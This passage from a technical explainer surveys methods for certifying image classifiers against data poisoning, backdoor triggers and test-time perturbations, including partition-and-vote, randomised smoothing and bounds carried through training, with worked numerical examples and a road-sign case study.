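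Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the winner's lead by two. The answer therefore survives this many additions and removals:

( votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ) / 2, rounded down

If the runner-up would win a tie, the lead counts as one vote smaller.

Suppose 50 networks vote on a photograph, with 30 votes for "cat", 12 for "dog" and eight for other classes. "Cat" leads by 18 votes, so the certificate covers nine additions or removals of training examples. Nine false examples in nine different parts of the training set could at worst produce a tie at 21 votes each, which "cat" wins because it has the lower class number. A tenth could make it 22 to 20 for "dog". Replacing an example can affect two parts, so it counts as one removal and one addition, and the certificate covers four replacements.

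The proof requires training to be deterministic, so that the same part always produces the same network. Levine and Feizi achieve this by sorting the examples in each part and fixing the random seed. The proof does not require a covering number, a bounded loss or any assumption about the source of the clean data.

Tests of the method used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of 39,209 German road signs in 43 classes, all with the Network-in-Network convolutional design. The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which certified accuracy is 50%.

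| Data | Parts | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy of one network | Additions or removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |
| Road signs | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 |
| Road signs | 100 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 4 |

No certificate can exceed k/2, so more parts allow larger certificates but leave each network fewer training images. On MNIST with 3,000 parts, each network trains on about 20 digits and is wrong half the time, yet the vote is right 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 250 lowers both clean accuracy and the typical certificate.

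Nine images are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, far less than the 10% of labels that were false in the main HR experiments. But those false labels were random, while the certificate covers the most damaging choice of nine images.

It may be impossible to tolerate many more false examples without a learner that needs fewer clean ones. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction requires at least m clean examples, a training set of n examples can tolerate only n/m false ones, up to a constant factor. Partition-and-vote reaches that order of magnitude if each part holds just enough examples for the most data-efficient learner. The conjecture has no general proof, and the constant factor could matter a lot in practice.

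Levine and Feizi's second method is for attackers who can change only labels, and it outperforms the general method because it uses data more efficiently. The images can be trusted, so the trainer can learn general image features from all of them without labels. Each network then learns from the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the second method's clean accuracy was 89.0%, compared with 44.5% for the general method, and its certified accuracy stayed at 50% or more up to 392 label flips.

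### Using each example more than once

Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation method tightens the certificate by using each example to train several networks. It splits the data into kd small parts and gives each part to d of kd networks. Each network still receives 1/k of the data, and each example still reaches 1/k of the networks.

Suppose k = 50 and d = 16, so there are 800 networks and a false example reaches 16 of them. Suppose also that ten of those 16 vote "cat" on this image, four vote "dog" and two vote for something else. If all of them switched to "dog", the lead of "cat" would shrink by two for each of the ten and by one for each of the two, so the largest possible loss is 22. It would be 32 if all 16 had voted "cat". For an attack with several false examples, the certificate adds up the largest such losses.

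On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy against 10 additions or removals rose from 46.4% to 50.3%, and clean accuracy stayed at about 70%. Certified accuracy against 20 additions or removals rose only from 19.4% to 19.9%. These gains required training 1,600 networks instead of 50.

Bagging, another related method, trains each network on a random sample of the data. Wang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, bagging certified less than 40% of test images against ten false examples, with a 0.1% chance of error, while partition-and-vote certified 46% with no chance of error.

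### Noise on the test image

Randomised smoothing, which *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) traces to two papers from 2019, was designed for evasion. The classifier makes many copies of the test image, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and gives the network's most common answer. Let p₁ be the probability of the most common answer under this noise and p₂ the probability of the second most common. No perturbation shorter than

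R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

in Euclidean distance can change the answer. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

The formula comes from the worst case among all networks that classify a share p₁ of the noisy copies as "cat". Moving the image by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart, the "cat" share falls most when the network's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. In that case the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p₁). This is the radius the formula gives when p₂ = 1 − p₁.

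With σ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.9, the radius is 0.32. Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a deep network, so the tester estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence limit. If the classifier gives the same answer for all 10,000 noisy copies, p₁ is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 0.80.

This radius is less than half the 1.74 needed to cover the usual per-pixel limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.25, certifying a radius of 1.74 would require about four trillion noisy copies, all classified the same way. More noise would enlarge the radius but make the image harder to recognise.

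The method works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. Formal verification has to analyse every layer, but it needs no sampling and can certify the original network instead of a noisy version.

### Noise on the training labels

The same argument applies to poisoning if we treat training and one prediction as a single function whose input is the training set. For label flips, the noise changes each training label at random with a fixed probability. The smoothed classifier returns the most common prediction over many rounds of adding noise and retraining.

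Suppose there are two classes, the noise flips each label with probability 0.1, and 90% of the trained networks answer "cat". This vote doesn't certify the prediction against even one changed label, because training might produce "cat" exactly when one particular label keeps its original value, which happens 90% of the time. If the attacker changes that label, the share falls to 10%. With a flip probability of 0.4, the same 90% vote certifies the prediction against up to ten changed labels, because each change has less effect on the distribution of the noisy labels. But the networks then have to learn from data in which 40% of the labels are wrong.

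Training thousands of networks takes a lot of computation, so in 2020 Rosenfeld and colleagues restricted the method to linear classifiers and calculated the vote analytically. Levine and Feizi compared this smoothed classifier with their own label-flip method, partition-and-vote. On CIFAR-10, the smoothed classifier kept a certified accuracy of 50% up to 175 flips, and partition-and-vote kept it up to 392. On MNIST, the smoothed classifier had a clean accuracy below 60% and couldn't certify most test images against 200 flips. Partition-and-vote reached 645 flips with a clean accuracy of 93.9%.

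### Bounds carried through training

Voting and smoothing both replace the original classifier with a new one. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) instead analyse ordinary training. For each parameter, they keep an interval containing every value it could have reached under any permitted poisoning.

At the start, each interval is a single point, the initial value. Each update then has three steps:

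1. For every example in the batch, bound the gradient over all parameters in the current intervals, both with the example as recorded and with the worst permitted change to it.
2. For each parameter, assume that the attacker falsifies the n examples in the batch that can move its gradient furthest.
3. Widen the interval to include every resulting update.

After training, the analyst bounds the network's scores on a test image over all parameter values in the final intervals. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted poisoning can change the prediction.

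The intervals can become much wider than the true range. In a simple example, a model has one parameter θ, which starts at zero, and training moves θ toward the average label. The gradient is θ minus the average label in the batch, and the step size is 0.5. All ten labels are 1, and an attacker may change one of them by up to 0.5, so the average lies between 0.95 and 1.05. After one update, the interval for θ is 0.475 to 0.525, which is exactly its true range.

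After the second update, the true range is 0.7125 to 0.7875, but the method gives 0.6875 to 0.8125 because it combines the lowest old value of θ with the largest gradient, which occurs only when θ is high. The error compounds with further updates. After ten, the computed interval is 5.7 wide, while the true range is 0.1 wide because training keeps moving θ back towards the average label.

Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. The bounds also weaken quickly as the network gets deeper, and they are especially loose for cross-entropy with many classes. If an attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the trainer has to clip the gradients, because a single example could otherwise move the parameters without limit.

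The MNIST test reduced each image to 32 features and allowed only label flips. The method sometimes certified more than randomised smoothing when there were few flips, but it never beat partition-and-vote. Partition-and-vote used 3,000 networks in that comparison, whereas carrying the bounds through training typically took less than twice as long as training one network normally.

The largest tests used networks pretrained on genuine data. One classified retinal scans as normal or abnormal, using two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters and a dense layer of 100 units. Only the dense layer learned from the suspect data, in batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing a rare condition that was new to the network. With about 600 false labels per batch, the certified accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before this extra training. With more false labels than that, the guarantee no longer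 shows that the new data helped.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the framework to differential privacy and to machine unlearning, the removal of an example's influence from a trained model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) makes the certificate exact by expressing the attack, the training run and the final prediction as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. Such problems can take exponentially long to solve, and this one grows with every training step.

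### Tampering before and after training

Partition-and-vote covers some backdoors without modification, even though the attacker also puts a trigger, such as a patch, on the test image. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that this requires a trigger that does not work on networks trained on clean data. The certificate for a stop sign with a patch then shows that the vote is the same as after clean training, when the patch has no effect. But ordinary networks are easy to fool by evasion alone, so an attacker can choose a trigger that violates this condition.

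Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, close this gap by running an evasion verifier on each network in the vote. A network abstains if the verifier can't prove that its answer survives every permitted trigger. In the worst case, the trigger makes all the abstaining networks vote for the runner-up, so the certificate covers

( proven votes for the winner − proven votes for the runner-up − abstentions ) / 2

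additions or removals, rounded down and with the same rule for ties. In the vote on the cat photograph, suppose the verifier can prove 25 of the 30 votes for "cat", nine of the 12 for "dog" and six of the other eight. Ten networks abstain, so the certificate covers (25 − 9 − 10)/2 = 3 additions or removals, compared with nine when there is no trigger.

In tests on an image backdoor, the method reduced the attack's average success rate from 90.2% to 0.7%. On a backdoor that disguised malware as harmless software, the rate fell from 66.4% to 2.2%. These results show that the defence works in practice against two known attacks, but they don't measure how much it can certify.

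*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022), an earlier method by the same three researchers, combines bagging with noise. It draws a random bag of training examples, randomly changes some of their features and labels, and adds the same kind of noise to the test input. The certificate covers an attacker who changes up to r training examples, altering at most s features or labels in each, and up to s features of the test input. The certificate has a small chance of error because it relies on sampling, and it takes hours to compute, compared with seconds for PECAN. The noise can also lower accuracy considerably.

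BagFlip measures an attack by how many features it changes, so its guarantee is no stronger when the attacker changes every pixel by only a tiny amount. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, allow separate limits on the number of false examples, the change to each one's features, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. They bound how much the noisy data can differ with and without the attack, then calculate how much that difference could change the vote.

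For example, suppose an attacker alters 600 of 60,000 training images and the test image, moving each by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.25. Each network trains on a bag of 100 images, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A bag contains one altered image on average, and 37% of bags contain none. Averaged over the number of altered images in a bag, the total variation distance between the noisy data with and without the attack is at most 0.27. If "cat" had 90% of the vote before the attack, it therefore keeps at least 63%.

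An earlier method, RAB, adds noise to the whole training set without drawing bags, so the noise must mask all 601 changes together. Their combined distance is 6.1, or 12 standard deviations of the noise, so a 90% vote is not enough to certify the prediction.

The experiments show the same advantage. On the task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with a Euclidean limit of 1 on the change to each image, RAB's certified accuracy was essentially zero beyond 0.5% poisoning, while the new method's was still more than 45% at 2%. But a classifier that always answers "1" would be right about half the time, and no attack could change its answer, so the result is useful only as evidence of progress. The method also requires training 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

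| Method | Tampering with training data | Tampering with the test input | Type of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagFlip | Up to r examples, at most s features or labels in each | At most s features | Small chance of error |
| PECAN | Up to r additions or removals | Anything the verifier can handle | Deterministic |
| Sosnin and colleagues | Up to n examples per batch | A limited change to each feature | Deterministic |
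| Rose and Oprea | Up to m examples, with limits on features and labels | A limited distance | Small chance of error |

*FullCert* (2024) also offers deterministic certificates for training and prediction together. In the backdoor test on retinal scans by Sosnin and colleagues, allowing each pixel value to change by 0.009 at test time reduced certified accuracy below 50%, even with no poisoning.

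### Poisoning that makes certification fail

An evasion certificate is computed for a network that has already been trained, so a poisoner can attack the certificates themselves. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes a backdoor whose trigger stops the verifier from certifying an image. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.02, 90.8% of clean images had certificates. The paper also tests whether deleting the least active neurons removes the backdoor. Even with 75% of them deleted, only 38.0% of the images with the trigger had certificates, and accuracy on those images was 63.6%, compared with 97.8% on clean ones.

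Such an attack doesn't produce a false certificate, but it harms a system that acts only on certified predictions and passes the rest to a person. An attacker could send that person thousands of images with the trigger.

### Checking the average after training

A population certificate can be computed after training. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds a finished model's average loss on any distribution within a given Hellinger distance of the one the test sample was drawn from. The squared Hellinger distance between P and Q is 1 minus the sum of √(P × Q) over all outcomes. The method treats the model as a black box and requires only that the loss be bounded.

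For error rates, the bound follows from the fact that sorting examples into right and wrong answers can't increase the distance between two distributions. If the model's error rate is p, its error rate at a Hellinger distance of up to ρ is at most

sin²( arcsin √p + arccos(1 − ρ²) )

as long as the angle in the outer brackets is no more than 90 degrees. With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 12.9%. A change of that size would, for instance, raise the share of night-time photographs from 20% to 32%. The allowance for sampling error is small, as for any model fixed before the tester draws the sample.

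The bound is useless against evasion, because perturbing every image slightly can raise the Hellinger distance to its maximum of 1. It suits changes in the proportions of different kinds of image, and the user has to decide how large a change to expect.

### One road-sign classifier

Suppose a carmaker builds a road-sign classifier partly from photographs sent in by the public. Its safety department wants to know how many signs the cars will misread in a year if attackers tamper with both the photographs and the signs. Because this number depends on the average error rate, the department needs a population certificate such as the HR guarantee, which cannot be obtained for photographs. If nobody tampers with the signs, the department can estimate the number directly from a genuine test set, even if some of the training photographs were false.

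A test set would not reveal an attack on one particular stop sign outside a bank. To judge that risk, the engineers need to know how many false photographs would change the vote on that sign. Levine and Feizi's 50-part classifier could certify half of its test signs against the addition or removal of 20 photographs. If the public sent in thousands of photographs, a single determined contributor could submit more than 20.

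Someone might also alter the sign itself. Randomised smoothing can certify that small changes spread over the whole image won't change the prediction, provided the training data were genuine. A sticker usually changes the image by more than the certified radius. If a contributor might have planted a backdoor that responds to the sticker, the engineers need a joint certificate covering both the training data and the input. PECAN can supply one only if its verifier can handle stickers of that size.

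If the carmaker already has a single trained network and doesn't want to replace it with 50, it could repeat the original training run and carry bounds through it. This would show which of the network's predictions poisoning could not have changed, though a deep network with 43 classes might have none. Before selling the cars in a country with longer nights, the carmaker could use the Hellinger bound to estimate how far the overall error rate might rise.
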